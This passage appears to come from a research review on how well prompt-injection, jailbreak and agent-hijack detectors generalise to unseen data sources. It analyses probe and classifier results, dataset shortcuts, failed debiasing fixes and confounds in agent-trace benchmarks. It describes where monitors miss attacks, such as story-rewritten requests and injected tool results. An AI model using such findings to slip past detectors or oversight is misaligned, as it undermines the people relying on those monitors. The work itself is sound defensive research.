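| Linear, end of user's message | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| Small neural network, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Attention-weighted, all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 |

The attention-weighted probe ranks prompts best within datasets but comes third when scores are pooled across datasets. Pooling lowers its AUROC by nearly 11 points, although part of that drop could arise because large datasets count for more in the pool. The linear probe at the end of the user's message, which is the most similar to Fomin's, loses less than two points. Its mean AUROC within datasets is far below its cross-validation AUROC of 0.998, which suggests that scores that aren't comparable across datasets explain only a small part of the gap for this kind of probe.

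The linear probe's recall was also lower under LODO. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 97.4% of attacks under cross-validation but an average of 38.9% under LODO, even though David and colleagues set a new threshold for each unseen dataset. The comparison is imperfect because the cross-validation figure covers all 29 datasets, while the LODO figure covers only the seven mixed ones, which may be harder. A fairer comparison would measure recall on the seven mixed datasets under both methods.

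A better threshold would raise F1 on some datasets in Fomin's benchmark. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav, and using 0.5 for every dataset lowered BIPIA's F1 by 17 points. But BIPIA's best threshold is weak evidence about the probe, because 95.3% of the dataset's prompts are attacks and flagging every prompt already gives an F1 of 0.976. The probe ranked BIPIA's prompts badly, with a within-dataset AUROC of only 0.655. For jayavibhav, the dataset with the largest gap, using 0.5 lowered F1 by less than one point, so the threshold can't explain its poor result.

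In a contrasting case from email research, a model's ranking held up on new sources but its threshold did not. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) tested word-list models on malicious email. One model had an average AUROC of 0.71 on four unseen sources that contained both classes, compared with 0.73 on a random split. But at the default threshold, it detected only 29% of the emails in Nazario, a source with only malicious emails. The small drop in AUROC does not make this a good detector, since 0.73 was already low and a detector that learns little from its training data can't get much worse on a new source.

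Differences in accuracy on unseen datasets can also come mainly from a different balance between false positives and missed attacks. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared two detectors in 12 transfers, each from one training dataset to one test dataset. The newer detector's accuracy was 1.59 percentage points higher on average, but its AUROC was only 0.0055 higher. Its mean false-positive rate was lower (32.6% versus 47.3%), but it missed a larger share of attacks (26.1% versus 16.7%).

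### New datasets and new kinds of attack

An unseen dataset may also contain a kind of attack missing from the training data. Once Mosscap includes Gandalf, it is the only source of password-extraction attacks in Fomin's benchmark, so leaving it out removes the whole category from training. A detector that catches 79.4% of an unfamiliar kind of attack might be doing rather well. The 20-point gap doesn't show that the detector relied on the password prompt in the other evaluation.

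To compare the effects of unfamiliar datasets and unfamiliar categories, Fomin also ran leave-one-category-out evaluation (LOCO), which removes all the datasets in a category at once.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

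When whole categories were removed from training, overall accuracy was 2.6 points lower than under LODO, and pooled AUROC was 2.8 points lower. The drop was large only for harmful requests, not for jailbreaks or indirect injections, which suggests that new kinds of attack were not the main difficulty. The harmful-request category consists of AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts produce similar activations in the model, so training on one had helped the probe recognise the other under LODO. The probe did 9.9 points better on the LLMail attacks when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also missing from training. Fomin suggests that those two datasets had added misleading cues.

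The LODO column doesn't quite agree with Fomin's main results, which imply about 68% for indirect injections, so differences of a point or less in the table mean little. Results also varied widely between datasets in the same category. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench's, even though the training data included AdvBench when HarmBench was left out.

Benign datasets provide a cleaner test because a new kind of attack cannot cause false alarms on them. The probe flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in the official test set, but 17.4% of those in the benchmark's sample when Enron was left out of training (LODO). Without Enron, most of the emails in the training data are attacks from LLMail and BIPIA, so the probe may have learned to associate email with attacks.

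David and colleagues found a much more extreme case in APIGen-MT, a collection of harmless conversations in which a model uses tools. All five probes flagged more than 97% of these conversations as attacks. The probes' training data included attacks on tool-using agents from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and harmless tool use from xLAM. David and colleagues attribute the result to a shift in the scale of the scores, but a probe that had learned to treat long tool conversations as attacks would produce the same result. Because APIGen-MT contains no attacks, AUROC can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

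The gap also appears when the comparison is restricted to mixed datasets, so it doesn't exist only because so many datasets have a single class. Fomin reports a weighted gap of 12.5 points on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, with individual gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points. This figure needs some caution because Fomin doesn't name the measure. Fomin also reports a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, which can't be an accuracy gap for the main probe. That probe was right on 63.1% of BIPIA under LODO, so its accuracy gap there could be at most 36.9 points, and the maximum for each of the other mixed datasets is lower.

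As a rough check, the gaps calculated from the published accuracies for jayavibhav, Qualifire, SafeGuard and Deepset average 11.8 points, or 14.9 when weighted by the number of prompts in the benchmark, so a gap of around 12 points on mixed datasets is plausible. This is good evidence that cross-validation overstates performance even where the dataset doesn't reveal the label, but different definitions of an attack could account for some of the gap.

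### When the test is too kind or too harsh

LODO overestimates a detector's performance when the held-out dataset is closely related to one in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench are one such pair, as the 26.5-point drop under LOCO shows. Fomin found that 10.5% of the benchmark consisted of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts in benign-only collections. LODO does not remove this leakage, although the paper says it does. When one dataset is held out, copies of its prompts in other datasets stay in the training data and may make the probe look more accurate on benign prompts than it is.

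Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing can be too harsh when a dataset is unlike anything the detector will meet in use. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated their own company's detector on 16 public benchmarks and included LODO among their checks. The detector scored far below average on one dataset, ILION-Bench, which they attribute to its unusual role-playing structure. But F1 on that dataset was only 74.6% even under ordinary cross-validation, so unfamiliarity was not the only source of difficulty. A company whose users never write such prompts could reasonably give this result little weight.

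The changed training data can also make LODO underestimate how well a deployed detector would perform. With Enron left out, the remaining training emails were mostly attacks, but a company would deploy a detector trained on Enron as well. LODO never tests that final detector, only 17 others, some of them trained on worse-confounded data. This matters less when a benchmark contains more datasets of each type, because leaving one out changes the training data less.

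*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) went further by training on a single dataset and testing on another, using Deepset, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and LLMail. Detectors transferred worst to AgentDojo, which contains long records of agents at work. This may be due as much to how narrow each training set was as to the detectors themselves.

An alternative that takes less compute is to train once and test on fixed sets from new sources. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trained detectors on AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset, then tested them on three such sets. One combined attacks from a new dataset with harmless prompts from NotInject that contain trigger words. Another used Qualifire, which includes both attacks and benign prompts but no deliberately misleading benign ones. Fixed sets let different researchers compare detectors on the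 same data, but the result depends on which few datasets are chosen, whereas LODO at least tests on each dataset in the benchmark.

### Detectors that outsiders cannot retrain

Researchers can't run LODO on a released detector unless they can repeat its training. They can still test the detector on many datasets and look for uneven results, as Fomin did with four released classifiers. The two probe rows below come from LODO, with thresholds set to match the false-positive rates of Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3.

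| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Password extraction caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Probe, strict threshold | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% | 0.4% |
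| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Probe, looser threshold | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% | 3.0% |

ProtectAI's classifier rarely flags a harmless prompt, but it misses 92% of indirect injections, close to the 91% it missed on BIPIA in Li and Liu's test. It also scores zero on harmful requests, though this is a less serious failure because the company built it to detect injections. Deepset's classifier has the opposite problem. It flags nearly every prompt, so it catches nearly everything it should but also flags 82.4% of benign prompts.

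The three perfect scores on password extraction are suspicious because Fomin gave these text classifiers the whole conversation, including the LIGHTHOUSE system prompt that all the attempts share. A classifier that flags conversations containing that prompt would catch every attempt, whatever the player wrote.

The probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.912, but it missed most attacks at the strict threshold. In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, it caught only about a fifth of jailbreaks and indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

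*Confidently Wrong* tested ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 with a threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the Deepset dataset. With the same threshold on other kinds of data, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. The missed attacks received an average attack probability of about 1% or less, so lowering the threshold from, say, 0.5 to 0.1 would catch few of them. A far lower threshold might catch more without flagging many harmless prompts, but only if harmless prompts score lower still.

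A released detector's training data may also include the benchmark that an outsider uses to test it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) directly compares one detector's published training data with the benchmark on which the detector had earned praise. Researchers can make this comparison only when the developer publishes the training data. Otherwise, even a dataset that is new to them may be one the detector was trained on.

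### Noticing that a source is new

An operator could try to detect when a new source appears, instead of expecting a detector to work on every new source. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach by holding out one jailbreak source at a time. The method measures how far each incoming prompt's activations lie from those of each known source, and how unusual that distance is among known examples. It averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if no known source fits well for three steps in a row.

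This method detected 45.8% of unseen sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%. When Qian and colleagues added either version to an existing detector, MTK or Prompt Guard 2, the share of successful jailbreaks sent for stricter review rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The method deliberately uses the source signal, which an attack detector might use by accident. But it assumes that every prompt in the stream is an attack, so it can't determine whether an unfamiliar prompt is an attack or an ordinary message from a new kind of user.

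## Finding the source signal and trying to remove it

A low score on an unseen dataset shows that a detector transfers poorly, but not which cues are responsible. Fomin looked for source cues in the detector's inputs and tried seven ways to stop the detector from relying on them. None raised performance on unseen datasets by more than 0.7 percentage points.

### Naming the dataset

Fomin trained a second classifier on the same activations that the attack detector uses, but labeled each example with the name of its dataset instead of "attack" or "benign".

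| Input to the dataset classifier | Datasets named correctly |
|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder features, layer 27 | 96.6% |
| Raw activations, final layer | 89.1% |
| Raw activations, layer 27 | 86.4% |

Picking one of the 18 datasets at random would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest, BIPIA, would be right 14.3% of the time.

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. The one Fomin used turns 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to a single concept, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it most. The features contain no more information about the source than the layer-27 activations they are computed from, so that information must be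 easier for a linear classifier to extract from the longer list. A dataset classifier's accuracy is therefore a lower limit on how recognisable the sources are.

An attack detector could be right on at least 86.5% of prompts in cross-validation just by identifying which dataset a prompt came from and answering with that dataset's more common label. This rule can be wrong only if it misidentifies the dataset (3.4% of prompts) or the prompt has its dataset's less common label (10.1%).

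A shortcut is available, but this doesn't show that the attack detector uses it, because Fomin trained the two classifiers separately, with separate weights. Image research shows that a network can encode the source without being trained to. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated Torralba and Efros's test on three large modern image collections. Their network identified an image's collection correctly 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. They then trained another network on the pooled images without collection labels. A linear classifier using that network's fixed features identified the collection 78% of the time.

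A dataset classifier may also rely on content that is relevant to the intended task. Liu and He found that the features their network learned were partly useful for recognising objects. Similarly, a classifier that tells AdvBench from Dolly may do so partly by recognising harmful requests, as an attack detector should.

Liu and He also ran a control that would suit prompt benchmarks. They divided a single collection at random into pretend datasets and trained a classifier to tell them apart. With enough images the task became too hard, because the classifier could only do it by memorising which image belonged to which dataset. High accuracy on the real collections must therefore come from differences between them. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers in many fields now use dataset classification to measure bias, for example to compare 15 collections of brain scans.

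### Coefficient retention

To find out which features the attack detector depends on, Fomin compared its weights before and after leaving out each dataset. Let w(j) be the weight of feature j in a detector trained on everything, and w₋ᵢ(j) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's coefficient retention is

r(j) = minᵢ [ w₋ᵢ(j) / w(j) ]

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.80 in the full detector, and weights of 0.78, 0.75 and 0.02 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. The ratios to the full weight are 0.975, 0.9375 and 0.025, so the feature's retention is the lowest of these, 0.025. Nearly all of its weight came from the third dataset.

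Fomin calculated retention for the 50 features with the largest weights and called a feature a shortcut if it kept half its weight or less. A second measure, the firing ratio, is how often a feature is active on attacks divided by how often it is active on benign prompts. These are the counts for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8 (pure) | 6 (context-dependent) |
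| Stable | 13 | 23 |

A pure shortcut identifies a dataset directly, as email formatting does for Enron. A context-dependent shortcut is active across several datasets, but how well it predicts an attack depends on which of them are in the training data. One such feature was much more common in attacks, but it kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left the jayavibhav dataset out of training. A check for features equally common in both classes would have missed it.

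Shortcuts made up 28% of the top 50 features for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. The division into pure and context-dependent shortcuts is even less stable. With a firing-ratio cut-off of 1.0, 11 of Llama's 14 shortcuts are context-dependent, but with a cut-off of 2.0 only one is. The firing ratio is also asymmetric between the classes. A feature that is active almost only on benign emails has a ratio near zero, so it falls below both cut-offs even though it separates the classes well.

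Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut in the sense used here. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts, more than any other dataset, but it also supplies nearly all of the password-extraction attacks. A feature that recognised such attacks would lose most of its weight without Mosscap because the detector would have few other examples to learn it from. High retention doesn't prove that a feature isn't a shortcut, either. LLMail and BIPIA both contain attacks in emails, so a feature for email formatting could keep much of its weight when only one of the two datasets is left out.

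The share of shortcuts is also a poor predictor of performance. When Fomin took features from the last token of the formatted prompt instead of the end of the user's message, the share of shortcuts rose from about 30% to 46%, but mean AUROC on the mixed datasets also rose, from 0.867 to 0.904.

Fomin also uses retention to explain individual decisions. A feature's contribution to a score is its activation multiplied by its weight, and Fomin multiplies this contribution by the feature's retention so that shortcuts count for less. This changed the 20 most important features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that moved up had a mean retention of 0.990, and those that moved down had a mean of 0.265, but multiplying by retention would produce this difference whether or not the explanations had improved. No human evaluation has tested the explanations.

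One published example suggests that some filter is needed. The prompt is a role-play jailbreak written entirely in English, yet a feature named "Non-English/encoding" made the third-largest contribution to its attack score. The name may be wrong, since it is based only on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Or the detector may have learned the link between attacks and foreign languages that the multilingual jailbreak dataset creates.

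### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin tested six fixes on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. All the changes below are for unseen datasets. Fomin doesn't name the measure for each change, but the results for single datasets suggest it is accuracy.

| Fix | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against source recognition | +0.4 |
| Projecting out 16 source directions | −1.75 |
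| Weighting prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and benign prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Deleting 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes with Llama's 8.4-point AUROC gap between cross-validation and LODO. The comparison is loose because the changes are in a different metric, but the gains are small by either measure.

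The weighting methods had little chance of success because they change how much each dataset counts, and a dataset that contains only attacks still does at any weight. If every dataset in Fomin's benchmark counted equally, a rule that used only the source would be right 89.9% of the time, the same as without weighting. Balancing the classes within a dataset can't help when the dataset has only one class, and Fomin's detector already balanced the classes overall by default.

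Adversarial training tries to remove the source signal from the features a network learns. Fomin used DANN, which trains a network with two outputs, one for the attack label and one for the dataset. The shared part of the network learns features that make the attack label easier to predict and the dataset harder to predict. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 points on average, but it rose by 13 points on BIPIA and fell by 9 on Mosscap. Fomin found no settings that both improved the average and gave stable results across repeated training runs.

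In the projection experiment, Fomin identified the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets and removed them before training the attack detector. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. LLMail is large enough for its gain to add about 2 points to overall accuracy, so the other datasets together must have lowered it by nearly 4. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. The source directions also held 9.2% of the attack detector's weight, compared with the 0.4% expected for random ones. Fomin concludes that the source and attack signals partly overlap.

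These results fit a wider pattern. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared nine training algorithms under identical conditions on image datasets, and ordinary training did at least as well on unseen domains as the eight methods designed to handle them. However, Fomin did not tune the fixes exhaustively, so some may work better with other settings.

### Why removal also damages detection

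Projection removes a concept by training a classifier to recognise it and then deleting the direction that the classifier uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain that this can go wrong when the concept is correlated with the main task, because the classifier will also use features that belong to the task. They prove that the classifier can do this even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy, because the task features can widen the margin between the two groups.

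As an illustration, suppose a prompt has two numbers. The first is +1 for attacks and −1 for benign prompts, and the second is +1 for emails and −1 for everything else. Most emails in the training data are attacks, so the email classifier gives the first number a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.8. Deleting that direction leaves a single value:

0.8 × (attack number) − 0.6 × (email number)

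An attack in an email now scores 0.2, and a benign prompt that isn't an email scores −0.2. The two were 2 apart on the attack number and are now 0.4 apart. The procedure has removed much of the attack signal, and the format of a prompt still affects its score.

Kumar and colleagues found that projection reduced the main classifier's accuracy more as the correlation grew, until the classifier was guessing at random. Projection also reduced the accuracy of classifiers that had never used the concept. A loss of accuracy after projection is therefore weak evidence that a detector was using the source. The problem is likely to be severe in Fomin's benchmark because many of its datasets contain only one class, so directions that separate AdvBench and LLMail from Dolly and Enron also separate attacks from benign prompts.

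Adversarial training has a related limit, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove in a general form. The simplest case is easy to derive. Suppose the training succeeds completely, so that the features have the same distribution in two datasets whose shares of attacks are a and b. A detector that uses these features must flag the same share p of both. Its error rate is at least |p − a| on one dataset and at least |p − b| on the other, so

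error₁ + error₂ ≥ |a − b|

If adversarial training removed the source signal completely, the detector's error rates on Enron, which has no attacks, and LLMail, which has only attacks, would add up to at least 1, so on average it would do no better than a coin toss. For WildJailbreak (90.5% attacks) and SafeGuard (30.3%), the average error would be at least 30%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods of this type "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ. In practice, adversarial training falls well short of complete removal, leaving some of both the source signal and the attack signal in place.

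Equal shares of attacks wouldn't be enough either. Zhao and colleagues construct two domains with equal shares of positive examples, where a single rule classifies both domains perfectly. They then align the domains so that the positive examples of one fall on the negative examples of the other. After that, any classifier's error rates on the two domains add to exactly 1.

A less ambitious aim is to hide the source only among prompts with the same label, so that attacks from LLMail resemble attacks from AdvBench, and benign emails resemble other benign text. This doesn't conflict with learning the label. But it doesn't remove cues that attack collections share with each other but not with benign collections.

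### What deleting 14 features can show

Fomin also deleted the 14 shortcut features found for Llama. The mean AUROC on the mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Performance on unseen datasets did not improve, although it would be expected to if these features caused the gap.

Fomin attributes this result to redundancy. If 20 features respond to email formatting, deleting five leaves 15 that carry the same information. The search covered only the 50 features with the largest weights, out of 131,072. Fomin could have tested this explanation by running the dataset classifier again after the deletion. If the classifier still identified nearly every dataset correctly, that would show the source signal had survived, but Fomin reports no such test.

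Another possible explanation is that some of the deleted features detected real attacks, so the harm from losing them cancelled out the benefit of losing the others. This would be consistent with deepset's AUROC rising by 2.8 points while jayavibhav's fell by 2.4. The average may also miss some of the effect because it covers only the mixed datasets, and 11 of the 14 shortcuts came from datasets with a single class.

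Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment shows that the detector doesn't need these features to perform as it does on the mixed datasets, but it can't rule out that the detector relies on source cues of some kind. The hospital experiment with controlled training sets is better evidence of causation, but nobody has reported an equivalent experiment on Fomin's benchmark.

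### Better data instead of better algorithms

Companies that deploy detectors have mostly worked on the training data and the detector's design, and some of their results under changed conditions are much better than Fomin's.

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones made by adding a request to the code of several software projects. They also tested the probes on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, which were not in any probe's training data.

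| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

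Adding long prompts to the training data almost eliminated missed attacks in long prompts, but it made training 22 times as expensive. A different design, trained only on short prompts, did nearly as well. The linear probe fails because it averages over the whole prompt, so a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only about 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt.

This is strong evidence that data and design can both solve a known problem, but the problem isn't a collection confound, because the usual training prompts were short in both classes and length didn't reveal the label. Neither solution helped much with the story attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data. Their training data included benign security questions that experts chose for their resemblance to attacks, which should make it harder for a probe to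 succeed by recognising the topic. But the paper doesn't compare probes trained with and without these questions.

Anthropic generates much of the training data for its misuse classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how a language model produces synthetic examples from a written "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible content. Producing both classes in the same way should remove many of the differences between them that appear in public datasets. But the developers also used large pools of other benign text, which could bring some of those differences back.

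*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, so at most 0.05% could have been false alarms. This is a good test on benign text from a new source, but it can't show how many attacks the system missed.

For attacks, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges written by testers whose work was not in the training data. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, their best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. Although the testers were new, the exchanges came from the company's own testing and covered the same subject as the training data (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), so this was an easier test than leaving out a whole dataset. The probe also flagged more benign scientific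 requests than the text classifiers did, which could mean that it relied partly on topic.

*AlignSentinel* (2026) is closer to Fomin's test. It trains a prompt-injection detector on its own eight-domain benchmark and reports strong results on two outside benchmarks. The detector also differs from Fomin's in using the model's attention patterns, so the results can't be attributed to the data alone.

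Martin and Roger (2026) provide the clearest evidence on training data in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* They fine-tuned language models to answer a yes/no question about a text. Training on synthetic conversations about cyberattacks improved the detection of dangerous actions in records of AI agents 75% as much as training on agent records did. Adding such conversations to a small set of agent records kept improving the results, even when conversations outnumbered records 14 to 1.

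The same training also taught the models a shortcut. When every training example comes with the same question, a model can ignore the question and still answer correctly. Martin and Roger took a model trained to recognise cyberattacks and asked it a new question about similar conversations, "Is the user French?" It still answered "yes" to the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before the training. Further training on general instructions largely corrected this but made detection slightly worse.

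These results suggest that well-chosen data helps more than any of the algorithms Fomin tried. Variety alone is not enough, though, since Fomin's detectors learned from 16 datasets at a time. No one has trained one copy of a detector on confounded data and another on purpose-built data, then compared them on the same unseen sources.

### When the two signals can be separated

Whether a detector can learn to distinguish signs of the source from signs of an attack depends on its training examples. If one source supplies both attacks and benign prompts, collected in the same way, the detector can't tell them apart by recognising the source and has to use something else.

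When each dataset contains only attacks or only benign examples, using several datasets of each class helps somewhat. A cue that occurs in only one of six attack datasets can't identify the attacks in the other five, so training may favour broader cues. But if all six differ from the benign datasets in the same incidental way, for example because they contain only prompts written for a test, comparing the six with each other won't reveal the difference.

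The source signal is hardest to remove when sources differ because their attacks differ. In Mosscap, every attempt to extract the password comes with the same system prompt. A detector that flags any conversation containing that prompt would therefore give the same answer on every Mosscap example as one that flags attempts to obtain the password. Reweighting the examples can't distinguish the two detectors, and deleting every feature that identifies Mosscap could also delete the ability to recognise password extraction. Telling them apart would require harmless conversations under the same system prompt, which the benchmark lacks.

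## Task, model and template signatures in records of AI agents, 2026

Each example in a prompt benchmark is a single piece of text, whereas an agent trace records a whole task, including the arguments and result of every tool call and sometimes the agent's reasoning.

Attacked and harmless traces can differ in task, model or template because of how researchers produced them. If the harmless jobs involve calendars and the attacked ones involve files, the tool names reveal the label. If one language model ran the attacked jobs and another ran the harmless ones, a detector can learn the two models' habits, such as how they phrase a search or how many calls they make. In a synthetic benchmark, a language model may write the entire trace, including the results of tools that don't exist, and its instructions for writing an attack can affect the wording throughout. The length of tool results depends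 on the tools, on whoever wrote the text and, in an injected result, on the attacker. Researchers also discard some runs, such as very short ones, which affects one class more than the other if it has more short runs.

A trace is also an incomplete record. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs a script called audit.py while editing a document. The script secretly creates a directory, which a later step deletes. The log shows only that the agent ran the script, and the directory is gone by the end, so labels based on the log and the final state would mark the attack as harmless. Better labels would fix that error but not remove the other differences between the classes.

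### Tasks the detector has already seen

Fu and colleagues built RAS-Eval, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use real tools. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from an early release of the benchmark. The sessions share 80 tasks, an average of about eight harmless and 47 attacked sessions per task. A random split therefore puts sessions from nearly every task in both the training and the test data.

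Zavrak compared a random split with a task-disjoint one, in which no task occurs in both parts. One detector used only metadata (the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments). The other used the text of the arguments and responses, converted to sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

| What the detector saw | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint split |
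|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Zavrak concludes that the metadata detector had memorised which tools go with particular tasks. But recognising a task reveals the label only if the share of attacks varies a lot between tasks. The number computed from the arguments could reveal the label more directly. It is a hash, so changing one character of an argument gives an unrelated number. Different models working on the same task may often pass the same arguments and so produce the same hash, while an attack that replaces an argument produces a different one. A detector could memorise the hashes for tasks in its training data, but they would be useless on new tasks. Results for each feature separately would show which explanation is right.

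Under either explanation, the problem lies in the split and resembles that of duplicates, so the right remedy is to use different tasks for training and testing. The size of the gap is uncertain, because 0.640 is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.106, and each test set had only about 16 tasks.

The best detector on the task-disjoint split was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It scored 0.975 using text embeddings pooled over the whole session, without the order of the calls. The wording of the arguments and responses is therefore nearly enough to separate the two classes.

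### Eight models for the harmless runs, one for the attacks

RAS-Eval's harmless and attacked sessions also differ in which models produced them, and a task-disjoint split doesn't remove this difference. Eight language models carried out the harmless tasks, but every attack targeted glm-4-flash, including the attacks on held-out tasks.

A detector could score well just by recognising which model produced a session. If glm-4-flash produced an eighth of the harmless sessions, a rule that treats every glm-4-flash session as an attack would flag all the attacks and 12.5% of the harmless sessions. Its AUROC would be (1 + 1 − 0.125) / 2, or about 0.94. Perfect recognition of the model would therefore have been enough to beat Zavrak's neural networks, which scored between 0.891 and 0.917 on text from new tasks.

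Zavrak checked for this shortcut by training a classifier on metadata to pick out glm-4-flash among the harmless sessions. Its AUROC was 0.41, which is below chance. This is some evidence that the metadata detector didn't rely on the model's identity, although the classifier had few glm-4-flash sessions to learn from. Zavrak didn't run the check on the text, where a model's style is more likely to show, and acknowledges that the text detectors may have used that style. Comparing harmless and attacked sessions from glm-4-flash alone would settle the question, but the release has too few harmless ones.

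The results for different types of attack suggest that the text detector responded to what the attacks changed, and not only to the model's style. In one run, it caught 86.9% of the attacks that changed both the arguments and the tool's responses, but only 36.8% of the 57 attacks that changed the arguments alone. Both types targeted glm-4-flash, so a detector that only recognised the model should have caught them about equally often.

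Fu and colleagues have since rebuilt RAS-Eval with 200 normal tasks and 800 attack tasks, and tested several models on it. Attacked runs from more than one model would allow a better check than Zavrak could make.

Zavrak also pooled RAS-Eval with ATBench, a curated set of 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions, and added 832 harmless sessions from a collection without attacks. Ranking the pooled sessions only by the share of attacks in their source dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.81. XGBoost scored 0.986 on this pool but 0.758 on ATBench alone. ATBench's shorter sessions and subtler attacks could explain much of the difference, but Zavrak warns that the detectors may have used source cues in the pool, and does not present the result as evidence that pooling helps.

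### How one model wrote AgentDrift

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) used a single model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, to invent all 12,536 traces in *AgentDrift*. The traces cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. No agent ran, and the tools weren't real. Each request to the model produced a complete trace, including the agent's reasoning, the tool results and a label for every step.

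The benchmark has 4,000 benign traces and 5,536 attacked ones. In a full hijack, the agent acts for the attacker from the injection to the end. In a partial hijack, it recovers after one or two steps, and in a delayed execution, it takes one harmful step among normal ones. The benchmark also has 1,500 failed attacks, in which the agent notices the injection and refuses, and 1,500 hard negatives with legitimate but alarming content, such as a genuine invoice the user has to pay.

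The model received different instructions for each kind of trace, including the three kinds of attack, and each set contained one worked example. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had good reason to be this explicit, since a less explicit draft had produced correct labels for attacked traces less than one time in ten. But separate instructions create the problem seen in SNLI, where crowd workers used different words depending on the kind of sentence they had to write.

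A program then rejected any trace that used a tool outside its domain's list or broke the rules for its category. It accepted 79% of the candidates, but the rejections were uneven. The banking domain has no tool for sending messages, and the model repeatedly attempted full hijacks by forwarding data. Only 256 of the 720 planned full hijacks in banking made it into the benchmark.

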